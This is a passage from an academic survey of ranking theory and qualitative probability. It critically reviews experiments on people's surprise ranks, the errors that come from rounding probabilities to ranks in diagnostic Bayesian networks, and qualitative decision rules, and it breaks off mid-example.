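Many writers have held that people find it easier to compare two possibilities than to assign them numbers. Ibeling and colleagues point out that ease of judgment is a poor guide to ease of inference. Inference with answers to questions like "Is flying more likely given a duck than swimming given a penguin?" belongs to a harder complexity class than inference with answers to questions like "Is flying twice as likely as singing?", even though the first question may seem simpler.

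Comparisons are also numerous. The eight worlds of the Tweety example form 256 propositions, which make 32,640 pairs to compare. People's comparisons often break even basic rules, such as that a proposition is at least as likely as anything that entails it. Comparisons do tend to be stable, but Ibeling and colleagues doubt that this is because they avoid numbers. A judgment that A is more than twice as likely as B may well be steadier than a judgment that C and D are equally likely, because a small change of mind is enough to overturn the judgment of equality.

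A ranking of the eight worlds takes eight whole numbers, and a probability function over them takes seven probabilities, since the eighth follows from the rest. System Z+ needs only the rules and their strengths, because it fills in everything else by assumption. Bayesian networks and maximum entropy also fill gaps by assumption, so if ranks are easier to obtain, it must be because each number is easier to give.

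Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, argue that rankings are easier to compute with and to obtain than probabilities. Ranks are whole numbers and do not have to add up to 1. When a new possibility comes up, a person only has to find its place among the others, whereas someone who uses probabilities has to adjust all of them. But that adjustment is needed only because probabilities have a fixed total. People could avoid it by giving relative weights, such as "French is fifty times as common as Spanish", and letting a computer convert them to probabilities.

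### Six experiments with students

Go and Anderson tested undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada to see whether people can give ranks at all and whether those ranks obey Spohn's laws.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168, online | Rank languages in Quebec, September temperatures in Boston, and a co-worker's taste in music |
| 2 | 63, in a laboratory | The same |
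| 3 | 200, online | Rank temperatures, music, the future value of a house and the outcome of a lottery, along with negations |
| 4 | 201, mostly online | Play hide-and-seek against a computer, then give ranks and probabilities |
| 5 | 209, online | Rank the possible colours of a ball drawn from an urn |
| 6 | 290, online | The same, then choose between bets; also rank colours for an urn where most of them are rare |

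Participants were told to answer 0 for something not surprising, a higher whole number for something surprising, and infinity for something impossible. One question concerned a person who had always lived in Quebec and spoke only one language. The median rank was 0 for French, 1 for English and 5 for Spanish, both online and in the laboratory. For Urdu it was 10 online and 7 in the laboratory. Participants in the first two experiments most often rated the task's difficulty as 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Go and Anderson report no such rating for probabilities, so these ratings do not show that ranks are easier to give.

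They describe the ranks as reliable because two groups of students produced similar medians. This doesn't show whether the same person would give the same ranks twice. Individual answers varied widely, partly because some people used a scale from 0 to 10 and others a scale from 0 to 100. For temperatures of 41 to 50 °C, the middle half of the answers spanned 94 points in both groups. The instructions defined 0 and infinity but no unit in between, so one student's 10 may mean the same as another's 100.

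Ranks were only loosely related to the same people's probabilities. The first two experiments measured probabilities with a grid of 100 cells that participants filled with possible outcomes. The computer first filled in the grid from each participant's own ranks, and the participant then adjusted it, so the grid was not an independent measure. If ranks are exponents of a small number, they should be proportional to the logarithms of the probabilities. A logarithmic curve explained about 4% of the variation in Experiment 1 and did worse than a flat line in Experiment 2. In the hide-and-seek game, where participants could learn the frequencies, it explained about 55%.

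### Negations and disjunctions

By the law of negation, at most one of A and ¬A can have a rank above 0. According to the paper's abstract, participants broke this law only in the lottery task. The discussion of Experiment 3 makes a weaker claim, that most participants followed the law in most scenarios, and the general discussion describes obedience as "far from the normative standard".

In the lottery task, participants imagined holding 900 of 1,000 tickets. Many expressed some disbelief both in winning and in losing. Go and Anderson attribute this to scepticism about gambling. Another possible explanation is that the question was about how surprised people would be, and someone can expect to be a little surprised by either result without believing that neither will happen.

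The urn experiments raise the same doubt. Every ball in the standard urn was red, black or yellow, so "black or yellow" was the negation of "red". In Experiment 6, Go and Anderson asked about four propositions, including these two. The median rank for this urn was 3, and they found no difference between the four propositions. Many participants therefore probably gave both "red" and its negation a rank above 0.

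The law for "A or B" held less well. A disjunction should have the lower of its two parts' ranks, but the median was usually between them.

| Disjunction | Parts, online | "Or", online | Parts, laboratory | "Or", laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Urdu | 5 and 10 | 8 | 5 and 7 | 6 |
| Jazz or opera | 3 and 6 | 5 | 4 and 7 | 6 |
| −9 to 0 °C or 1 to 10 °C | 6 and 2 | 2 | 5 and 1 | 2 |

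Go and Anderson conclude that people average the two ranks, but this describes the medians better than individuals. In Experiment 1, about 39% of answers equalled the lower rank, 35% equalled the higher one, and only 27% lay between them. The laboratory results were similar. In Experiment 3, which used pairs whose ranks were further apart, 31% of answers equalled the lower rank, 16% equalled the higher one, and 37% lay between them. Different participants may have followed different rules or read the question differently.

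This result counts against ranking theory as a description of how people think, but it does not favour probability. "Spanish or Urdu" cannot be less probable than "Spanish", so someone who finds it more surprising also breaks the laws of probability. The answers even violate the one condition that Friedman and Halpern impose on every plausibility measure, that a set must be at least as plausible as any of its subsets.

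### Learned frequencies

In Experiment 4, students played hide-and-seek in a house with three rooms. Each computer opponent chose rooms with fixed probabilities, such as 80%, 15% and 5%. After 70 turns of seeking and 70 of hiding, the student gave ranks and probabilities for each room, in random order. Go and Anderson started with 268 students and excluded 67 for extreme errors in their probabilities, such as giving three that added up to 3. They applied no such test to the ranks, so the exclusions may have favoured probabilities.

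They conclude that the students' ranks matched the true probabilities more closely than their stated probabilities did. The evidence comes from the one opponent who chose all three rooms equally often. In the hiding task, 56% of students gave ranks that matched the true distribution to within a small tolerance, while 31% gave probabilities that did. In the seeking task, the figures were 58% and 34%.

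But this test was easier for ranks, because any three equal ranks counted as a perfect match, whether they were all 0 or all 7, while each probability had to be close to one third. Across all the opponents, stated probabilities correlated more strongly with the true probabilities (0.87) than ranks did (0.77). That comparison favors probabilities, because correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and ranks are not supposed to vary linearly with probability. Together, the results show that students who had watched an opponent could express what they had learned in either form, but not that ranks are more accurate.

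### The Ellsberg urn

The last two experiments used a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls: 30 are red, and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If people prefer the likelier win, no single probability function explains both choices, because the first would mean that red is more probable than black, and the second that black is more probable than red.

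Go and Anderson looked for the same pattern in ranks, where "red" is less surprising than "black" but "black or yellow" is less surprising than "red or yellow". They found it in 6.4% of participants in Experiment 5 and 8.6% in Experiment 6. In the first round of bets in Experiment 6, 49% of the same participants showed it. When Go and Anderson randomly reassigned the ranks for each proposition among the participants, the pattern appeared in about 21% of cases, so the way people use numbers does not explain the low rate. They also tested an urn with 1 red ball, 2 black or yellow balls, and 997 green balls. The median rank rose from 3 to 98, but the pattern remained rare, at 5.2%.

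Much of the difference between ranks and bets is probably due to the response format, since a participant can give two colours the same rank but has to choose one of two bets. In Experiment 5, 41% of participants ranked all the propositions equally, so they could not show the pattern. In Experiment 6, participants placed each bet four times and could show indifference by choosing each option twice. When Go and Anderson combined the four rounds, only 1.4% showed the pattern, fewer than with ranks. Allowing ties therefore seems to matter more than whether participants rank or bet.

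The two questions also measure different things. Someone may find red and black equally unsurprising and still prefer to bet on the colour whose chances are known. Differences between participants' ranks barely correlated with how often they chose each bet (0.07). The ranks do not explain the bets, though asking for them may be a good way to keep attitudes to risk out of a measurement of belief.

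The participants were students at one university, mostly about 20 years old, who took part for course credit. The results show that people can use ranks after brief instructions, but not that experts could supply the ranks or rule strengths that a reasoning system needs. The experiments also did not test the part of the theory that distinguishes ranks from ordinary ratings of surprise. No participant gave a conditional rank or revised earlier ranks after a new report, so we don't know whether the gaps between people's numbers determine how much evidence it would take to change their minds.

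## What is lost when probabilities are rounded to ranks

A simple rule converts probabilities into ranks, so someone who already has probabilities does not need to ask for ranks separately. In theory, a rank is the exponent of an infinitesimal ε, but the probabilities in a working model are ordinary numbers such as 0.02 or 0.7. The conversion therefore needs an ordinary number for ε, and that number determines how much information the ranks keep.

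### Choosing ε

Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper from 1994, give a probability p the rank k for which

εᵏ⁺¹ < p ≤ εᵏ.

With ε = 0.1, probabilities above 0.1 get rank 0, those between 0.01 and 0.1 get rank 1, and those between 0.001 and 0.01 get rank 2. The ranks do not distinguish 0.09 from 0.02, or 0.9 from 0.2. With a smaller ε, probabilities that share a rank can differ by a larger factor.

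| Probability | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

One can calculate with probabilities and round the answer to a rank, or round the inputs to ranks and calculate with those. If ε is infinitesimal, both methods give the same ranks. Darwiche and Goldszmidt describe a trade-off when ε is an ordinary number. A tiny ε makes the two methods agree, but often only because nearly everything has rank 0. If all the probabilities in a model lie between 0.05 and 0.95, any ε below 0.05 gives every one of them rank 0, and the agent believes nothing. A larger ε preserves more distinctions, but the two methods can disagree because calculating with ranks does not account for small probabilities adding up.

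*Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities*, a 1995 paper (Goldszmidt, 2013), gives an example similar to the machine with a hundred parts. Suppose an event requires 22 independent conditions, each with probability 0.9, and ε is 0.1. An agent who rounds each condition's probability to a rank before combining them believes that the event will happen. But the event's probability is just under 0.1, so an agent who calculates that probability first and then rounds it believes that the event won't happen.

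Rounding can even reverse the order of two propositions. *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (Giang and Shenoy 2013, dating from 1999) gives an example with four worlds, whose probabilities are 0.5185, 0.2308, 0.1538 and 0.0969. With ε = 0.2, their ranks are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The last two worlds together have a probability of 0.2507, which is higher than the second world's 0.2308, but their combined rank is 1, which makes them less plausible than the second world, whose rank is 0.

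Giang and Shenoy's remedy does not use ε. It goes through the worlds from most to least probable and moves up one rank only after a world that is more probable than all the later ones together. The four worlds then get ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the two propositions tie. Giang and Shenoy prove that this conversion never reverses an order, and that no other conversion with this property produces more levels. But the gaps between ranks no longer show how much the probabilities differ. Two worlds with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 get ranks 0 and 1, and so do two worlds with 0.999 and 0.001.

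Even with the remedy, rounding before learning something can still give a different result from rounding afterward. Three worlds with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 all get rank 0. If the agent then learns that the third is false, the other two stay at rank 0 and it favors neither. If it conditions the probabilities first, they become 0.57 and 0.43, and converting them to ranks makes it believe that the first world is the actual one. Giang and Shenoy prove that their conversion agrees with conditioning, but only for probabilities constructed from ranks.

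### A car that will not start

How much these errors matter in practice depends on the model. In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013, first published in 1994), Henrion, Provan and colleagues tested the conversion on a Bayesian network for diagnosing why a car will not start. The network had nine specific faults, such as a bad fuel pump or a loose fan belt, and three catch-all causes for everything else. The evidence consisted of ten findings, such as whether the lights worked.

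For each of the twelve faults, Henrion and colleagues set every finding to its most likely value given that fault. They then removed findings one at a time, starting with the most expensive to check, but always kept the finding that the engine would not start. Four of the faults were also findings, so they left each of these out of the findings for its own cases. This produced 116 cases.

The ranking method returned a "plausible set" of the faults with the lowest rank. To compare this method with the numerical one, Henrion and colleagues divided a probability of 1 equally among the faults in the set and gave all other faults 0. They scored each method by the average probability it gave to the true fault.

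In a first trial on 72 cases, ranks scored best with ε at 0.1 or 0.2, and slightly worse at 0.01 and 0.001. The conversion worked best with these larger values even though its justification assumes infinitesimal ε. Henrion and colleagues used 0.1 from then on. As the number of findings rose from one to ten, the average plausible set shrank from 7 faults to 1.21, and the scores of both methods rose from about 0.15 to about 0.47.

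The plausible set averaged only 1.21 faults, and its score of 0.47 means that it often missed the true fault. The numerical method did no better, and Henrion and colleagues explain that the network could not distinguish some kinds of fault. The choice of cases probably contributed, because they included rare and common faults about equally often, while both methods favour the more common fault when the findings do not separate two candidates.

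In the main test, Henrion and colleagues multiplied the faults' prior odds, meaning their odds before any evidence, by up to 1,000.

| Odds multiplied by | Mean prior | Highest prior | Score of ranks compared with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | About the same |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.010 | About the same |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.048 | About the same |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.091 | About the same |
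| 300 | 0.089 | 0.231 | Much lower |
| 1,000 | 0.214 | 0.500 | Much lower |

The drop comes between the fourth and fifth levels, where the highest prior first exceeds ε. Up to the fourth level, every fault has a rank of at least 1, so the agent initially disbelieves each one. At the fifth, at least one fault has rank 0 before anyone looks at the car. This suggests that the limit of about 0.03 depends on ε and on how much the priors vary.

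The scoring method favoured ranks. Suppose the evidence leaves two possible faults, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A method that reports these probabilities scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that assigns all the probability to the likelier fault averages 0.7. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013), a study from 1996 that used the same kind of score, acknowledges that the score is not "proper", meaning that reporting one's true probabilities does not always maximize it. The scoring method may be why ranks seemed to do slightly better than probabilities with a medium number of findings, though the difference was not statistically significant.

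Henrion and colleagues also ran 72 cases in which they converted the faults' ranks back to probabilities, as powers of 0.01, and used ordinary probability calculations. The results closely matched those of the ranking method. So in this network, replacing addition with the minimum made little difference once the priors were far enough apart.

### The order of faults and the strength of belief

Darwiche and Goldszmidt used a similar car network but compared the whole order of six faults. They assumed throughout that the engine did not start. Their eight runs covered every combination of whether the fuel gauge read empty, whether the lights worked, and whether the engine turned over.

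With ε = 0.2, ranks and probabilities ordered the faults the same way in all eight runs, apart from ties in the ranks. With ε = 0.02, the most probable fault was not ranked first in three runs, and the gauge read empty in all three.

| Lights | Engine turns over | Order by probability | Order by rank, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Yes | Empty tank, fuel pump, spark plugs | Fuel pump, then empty tank, then spark plugs and alternator tied |
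| Work | No | Empty tank, fuel pump, starter | Fuel pump, then empty tank, starter and spark plugs tied |
| Do not work | Yes | Empty tank, fuel pump, alternator, battery | Fuel pump, then alternator and battery tied, then empty tank |

If a car's gauge read empty, a mechanic who followed these ranks would check the fuel pump before the tank. Darwiche and Goldszmidt describe all three cases as a swap of the top two faults, but in the last one the empty tank fell to fourth place. They trace the errors to the table that gives the chance of the engine starting under various conditions. With ε = 0.02, four rows gave rank 0 both to starting and to not starting, so the ranks in those rows didn't show which to expect. With ε = 0.2, every row gave the two outcomes different ranks.

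The ranks differed from the calculated probabilities more in strength of belief than in order. With ε = 0.02, the agent using ranks was too confident about the fuel pump in all four runs where the engine turned over. It believed the pump was faulty, whereas rounding the calculated probabilities left the question open. But in two of those runs, where the lights did not work, the agent left open whether the battery and the alternator were faulty, although the rounded probabilities implied that neither was.

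Darwiche and Goldszmidt conclude that ranks and probabilities agree on the most plausible faults, so precise numbers may not matter for recommending repairs. Their results support this for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = 0.02. The results also come from too few runs to show how to choose ε for a network whose correct answers are unknown.

### Chains and forks

The disagreements led Darwiche and Goldszmidt to analyse two simple structures. The first is a chain, such as an alternator that affects the charge delivered, which affects the battery. Suppose each variable is true with probability 0.8 if the previous one is true, and with probability 0.2 if it is false. The first variable turns out to be true. The probability that a variable m links away is also true is

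0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ᵐ.

With ε = 0.2, each break in the chain, where a variable differs from the previous one, has rank 1. A later variable can be false only if the chain breaks at least once, and one break is enough, so its being false has rank 1 no matter how far along the chain it is.

| Links from the observation | Probability of being true | Firmness of belief, rounding the answer | Firmness of belief, calculating with ranks |
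|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

A longer chain has more places where it could break. Probabilities add up these possibilities, while ranks count only the least surprising one. After ten links the observation is almost worthless as evidence, yet the agent using ranks is as sure as it was after one. (Goldszmidt suggests that the probability could even fall below ε in a long chain of this kind, but it never falls below one half.)

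The second structure is a fork, in which one cause has several effects. For example, a loss of battery power affects both the lights and the radio. Suppose the cause has a prior probability of 0.04, and each effect occurs with probability 0.8 if the cause is present and 0.2 if it is absent. The agent observes some of the effects and wants to predict whether another will occur. With ε = 0.2, the cause starts at rank 2, and the calculation is as follows.

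| Effects observed | Probability of the cause | Belief about the cause | Probability of another effect | Belief about another effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | Absent, firmness 2 | 0.22 | Will not occur, firmness 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | Absent, firmness 1 | 0.29 | Will not occur, firmness 1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | No opinion | 0.44 | No opinion |
| 3 | 0.73 | Present, firmness 1 | 0.64 | Will occur, firmness 1 |
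| 4 | 0.91 | Present, firmness 2 | 0.75 | Will occur, firmness 1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | Present, firmness 3 | 0.79 | Will occur, firmness 1 |

Each observation raises the probability of another effect towards a limit of 0.8. With ranks, the agent switches from disbelieving that another effect will occur to believing it, and the belief then gets no stronger, because the agent can't be surer of an effect than the link from the cause allows. Rounding the probabilities at the end would give a third result. The probability of another effect stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so with ε = 0.2 the agent would have no opinion at any stage.

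Darwiche and Goldszmidt start the cause at rank 5, although a probability of 0.04 rounds to rank 2. The pattern is the same, but the agent then needs five observations to reach the point of having no opinion. (They print six, but their equations give five.)

In both structures, ranks give the correct direction of belief but the wrong strength. This fits the car results, where the order of faults held up better than the firmness of belief. The errors in strength matter when the agent later revises its beliefs.

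### Beyond one car

The two experiments show that rounding can be harmless for picking out a likely fault when faults are rare and ε is well chosen. However, both involved the same small domain. As Henrion and colleagues point out, their network had few loops and short chains, and the chain analysis implies that ranks do worse as chains get longer. Their cases also contained only typical findings, so none involved a faulty car with a misleading symptom. Both experiments derived the ranks from existing probabilities, so they do not show whether a mechanic could supply good ranks directly.

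*Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions* (Druzdzel 2013), also from 1994, gives a reason to expect this in some larger models. The probability of a world in a Bayesian network is a product of one factor per variable. If most factors are close to 0 or 1, the products differ by many orders of magnitude, and a few worlds have most of the probability. With ten yes-or-no variables whose values always have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the most probable of the 1,024 worlds has a probability of 0.35. With 0.7 and 0.3, it has a probability of only 0.03, and the least surprising world is a poor substitute for the sum. Druzdzel also examined 13 variables from ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. Of their 525,312 possible combinations of values, one had a probability of 0.52, and fewer than sixty had a combined probability of 0.91.

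Later medical studies tested imprecise probabilities instead of ranks. In the 1996 study, Henrion and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases, the largest with 245 variables. Even very large errors only modestly reduced the average probability assigned to the true diagnosis, which they think helps explain the small differences in the car experiment. But the noisy networks still added probabilities, so this result shows the effect of imprecise inputs, not the effect of giving up addition.

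In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) object that the average probability of the true diagnosis does not show how that diagnosis compares with its rivals. In their liver-disease network, the average even rose as they added noise. When they counted correct diagnoses instead, noise lowered accuracy in every model they tested, though small amounts had little effect. Errors that made probabilities more extreme did much less harm than errors that made them more even. Rounding to ranks produces both kinds of error, since it treats improbable values as negligible and all values above ε as equal.

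Two later methods for planning and decisions have the same limits. Bonet and Pearl (2013), in *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, report that a standard planning equation usually cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones when it uses only orders of magnitude, because such quantities do not grow when added. Marinescu and Wilson (2012), in *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, rounded both probabilities and payoffs in random decision problems and found that a smaller ε led to worse choices. In their example of whether to drill for oil, all 128 possible plans tied when ε = 0.001.

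Goldszmidt's algorithm avoids most of these problems by using ranks only to decide which parts of a probability calculation to skip. He tested it on planning networks with around a hundred variables, where the exact calculation splits into about 20 million cases. Identifying the cases to skip took about 50 milliseconds. The probabilities of a variable's values should sum to 1, so any shortfall is the total probability of the skipped cases.

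| Method | Time | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks with ε = 0.2 | About 2 minutes | 0.5 |
| Ranks with ε = 0.1 | Nearly 4 minutes | Under 0.05 |
| Ranks with ε = 0.01 | About 6 minutes | Under 0.002 |
| All cases | 9 hours | 0 |

Here a smaller ε gives better answers, because the algorithm skips fewer cases and still adds up the probabilities of the rest. The saving depends on a few cases having most of the probability. In the planning networks and an expanded car network, adding up fewer than 5% of the cases left an average shortfall of about 0.001. For ALARM, the algorithm needed 72 of the 108 cases, and the exact calculation took less than a minute anyway. Goldszmidt cautions that the nine-hour figure comes from one exact algorithm and that he had not yet compared his method with others.

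## Choosing what to do with probabilities and with rankings

Goldszmidt's algorithm uses ranks to save time, but it still sums probabilities in its last step. Several theories of choice try to use only ranks or plausibility orders.

### What expected utility requires

The zoo that is thinking of a net for Tweety's enclosure would pay £100 to avoid a possible loss of £2,000. In units of £20, the net costs 5 and an escape costs 100. If an act f leads to the outcome f(s) in state s, its expected utility is

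EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), over all states s.

Suppose that the net always works and that utility is simply minus the amount lost.

| Chance of escape without the net | Expected loss without the net | Loss with the net | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 5 | No net |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.08 | 8 | 5 | Net |

Escape probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08 both round to rank 1 at ε = 0.1. Any rule that uses only the rank of an escape therefore selects the same act in both cases, although the better act differs.

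Expected utility can distinguish the two cases because it puts chances and losses on a common scale. We can measure how bad a loss of 5 is by finding the chance of losing 100 that the zoo would consider just as bad as losing 5 for certain, which here is 0.05. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based their theory of utility on such comparisons, which express the value of an outcome as a probability.

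The order of the outcomes is not enough for this. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013), a paper from 1999, gives an example with two equally likely states and four outcomes. One act leads to the best outcome or the worst, and another leads to the second-best or the third-best. If the utilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the first act is better, because it averages 0.6 and the second averages 0.5. If they are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the outcomes are in the same order, but the second act is better, because the first now averages 0.4 and the second 0.5.

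### Utilities as orders of magnitude

In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, which dates from 1993, Pearl (2013) also gives outcomes whole-number ranks. An outcome with utility rank i is worth about 1/εⁱ, and one with rank −i is worth about −1/εⁱ. Rank 0 means "bearable", 1 "very desirable" and −1 "very undesirable". Pearl assumes that probabilities and utilities share the same ε, so a probability of order εᵏ times a utility of order 1/εⁱ is of order 1/εⁱ⁻ᵏ, and each step of surprise cancels one step of value.

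To evaluate an act, we subtract each good outcome's rank of disbelief from its utility rank and call the largest result n⁺, or 0 if none is positive. We do the same for the bad outcomes, ignoring the minus signs on their utility ranks, to get n⁻. The utility rank of the act is n⁺ − n⁻, unless the two are equal and above 0, in which case Pearl calls the act ambiguous. An agent ought to do A if doing A has a higher utility rank than not doing it.

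In Pearl's example, rain has rank 0 on a cloudy day and rank 1 on a clear one, and being caught in it without an umbrella has utility rank −1. On a cloudy day, leaving the umbrella to chance has utility rank −1 and taking it has utility rank 0, so one ought to take it. On a clear day, rain's surprise rank of 1 offsets the harm, so both options have utility rank 0 and there is no reason to take the umbrella.

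The rule does less well with the net. With ε = 0.1, a loss of 100 has utility rank −2. If an escape has rank 1, going without the net has utility rank −1. The net's cost of 5 is less than 10, so it has rank 0, and under the rule the zoo should buy the net whether the probability of escape is 0.02 or 0.08. If the zoo counts in pounds instead, a loss of £2,000 has rank −3, and going without the net ties with paying £100 for it at rank −2. The rule's advice therefore depends on the currency unit, whereas expected utility gives the same answer in any unit.

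Pearl says the theory deals only with substantial improvements, by a factor of roughly 1/ε. That would justify a tie between two acts whose expected losses are 5 and 8, but not telling the zoo to buy the net when the chance of escape is 0.02, because the net then makes things worse on average.

A different problem arises when great success and disaster are both unsurprising results of an act. The expected utility is then C₁/ε − C₂/ε, and the ranks do not determine which of the constants C₁ and C₂ is larger. Pearl suggests treating such an act as a disaster, because "ought" statements often warn against gambles of this kind, but he allows other attitudes. *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, a 1995 paper (Wilson 2013), instead lets the sum of a gain and a loss of the same order of magnitude be positive, negative or zero, and of that order or any smaller one. This is accurate but weak. Although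 a gain is better than nothing, the calculus does not rank a gain together with a loss of the same order above a loss of that order alone, because the two losses may differ in size.

Wilson's rules for addition also reveal an error in Pearl's formula. If an act has n⁺ = 3 and n⁻ = 2, Pearl gives it utility rank 3 − 2 = 1. But 1/ε³ − 1/ε² is of order 1/ε³, so the rank should be 3. By Pearl's formula, an agent would prefer a guaranteed gain of rank 2 to this act, which is far more valuable. Wilson therefore defends only an amended version of the theory.

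### Measuring value in ranks

In a paper from 2000, *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, Giang and Shenoy (2013) start from axioms about preference, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. They consider lotteries whose prizes have ranks instead of probabilities. A "standard" lottery has only two prizes, the best and the worst, and we can write it as a pair of ranks. In (0, 3), the best prize has rank 0, meaning it is unsurprising, and the worst has rank 3. At least one of the two ranks must be 0. The axioms are as follows.

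1. The agent can put all the prizes in order.
2. A lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is as good as the single lottery that results from Spohn's laws, adding ranks along each path and taking the minimum over paths.
3. Replacing a prize by an equally good one makes no difference.
4. For every prize, some standard lottery is exactly as good.
5. The agent can put all the lotteries in order.
6. Among standard lotteries, the agent prefers those that give more reason to expect the best prize.

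The fourth axiom provides the common scale by expressing the value of every prize in ranks. Giang and Shenoy prove that an agent who satisfies all six axioms evaluates a lottery by adding each prize's rank to both numbers in that prize's pair, then taking the minimum of the first numbers and the minimum of the second. This is the expected utility formula translated into ranks.

In their example, a woman plans to build a house in an earthquake zone. She believes, with firmness 1, that an earthquake of intensity 4 will occur. For each intensity from 0 to 12, she names a lottery between no damage and complete destruction that she considers as good as an earthquake of that intensity. These are some of her judgments.

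| Intensity | Rank | Equally good lottery | Lottery with the rank added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 4) |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 5 | 1 | (3, 0) | (4, 1) |
| 12 | 7 | (21, 0) | (28, 7) |

The lowest first number is 1 and the lowest second number is 0, so her situation is worth (1, 0). That is worse than an earthquake of intensity 3 and better than one of intensity 4. Giang and Shenoy conclude that she should build a house that can survive intensity 4, though the calculation only rates the danger and does not compare the costs of different houses.

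The result also leaves out a great deal. If an earthquake of intensity 12, which would destroy everything, were as unsurprising as one of intensity 4, the last entry would become (21, 0), but the minimum would still be (1, 0). The minimum stays the same because she already treats intensity 4 as no better than a lottery in which destruction is unsurprising.

Giang and Shenoy acknowledge that their scale cannot make all the distinctions that probabilities can. For example, if a lottery offers a prize worth (0, 3) at rank 0 and a prize worth (0, 2) at rank 1, the lottery is worth (0, 3), as much as the better prize for certain. The zoo's two options also tie. Losing 5 is as bad as a 0.05 chance of losing 100, which has rank 1, so buying the net is worth (0, 1). Going without it is also worth (0, 1), whether the probability is 0.02 or 0.08.

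### Optimistic and pessimistic choice

Dubois and Prade proposed two rules for possibility measures, on which a fully possible state has the value π(s) = 1 and an impossible one 0. If u also runs from 0 to 1, the pessimistic and optimistic values of an act f are

v⁻(f) = min over s of max{1 − π(s), u(f(s))}

v⁺(f) = max over s of min{π(s), u(f(s))}.

An act is good for a pessimist if every bad outcome is hardly possible, and good for an optimist if some outcome is both good and quite possible. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013) derive both rules from Savage-style axioms and point out that the general formula behind them is a median, whereas expected utility is an average.

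These rules involve no addition or multiplication, but Fargier and Perny show that they need more than an order of states and an order of outcomes. Suppose one state has possibility 1 and the other 0.5. The first act leads to the best of four outcomes in the more plausible state and to the worst in the other. The second act leads to the second-best outcome in the more plausible state and to the third-best in the other.

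| Utilities, from best to worst | Pessimistic value of the first act | Pessimistic value of the second act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In the less plausible state, an outcome matters only if its utility is above 1 − 0.5. None of the lower utilities is above this threshold, so with them the pessimist considers only the more plausible state. The higher utilities are all above it, and the pessimist then considers the worst outcome in either state. The two separate orders do not determine whether each outcome is above or below each degree of possibility, so someone has to specify this.

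Whether to buy the net depends on this judgment. Let α be the possibility of an escape. A pessimist values going without the net at 1 − α and buying it at the utility of losing 5, and so buys it if that utility is above 1 − α. If α comes from the rank of an escape, it is the same whether the probability of an escape is 0.02 or 0.08. An optimist never buys the net, however cheap it is, because the best outcome is fully possible without it.

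Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, object that each rule treats about half of all lotteries as equal. A pessimist values a lottery no more than getting the worst prize for certain if the worst prize is fully possible. In an example from their earlier paper, a pessimist considers a certain loss of $1,000 at least as good as a lottery in which losing $1,000 and winning $1,000,000 are equally possible. An optimist makes the opposite mistake and considers getting the best prize for certain no better than a lottery in which the best and worst prizes are both fully possible.

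Giang and Shenoy's theory removes these ties by using pairs, as before. If there are four degrees of possibility, there are seven standard lotteries between the best prize and the worst, and the theory puts each on its own level. A pessimist treats the four lowest as equal, and an optimist treats the four highest as equal. Giang and Shenoy add that a theory of choice should not require people to classify themselves as optimists or pessimists, since attitudes to risk belong in the utilities. They acknowledge that they still need a common scale, because uncertainty can be traded against utility only if the two are comparable.

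### Choosing without a common scale

A person may be able to order states by plausibility and outcomes by value without being able to compare plausibility with value. In their 1997 paper *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013) study the most natural rule for such a person, which they call "lifting". Under this rule, an act f is at least as good as g if the states where f does at least as well as g are together at least as plausible as the states where g does at least as well as f.

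If probabilities measure plausibility, the rule can lead in circles. Take three bets on a bird picked at random.

| Bet | Flies and sings | Only flies | Only sings | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | £20 | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| g | £10 | £0 | £20 | £10 |
| h | £0 | £20 | £10 | £20 |
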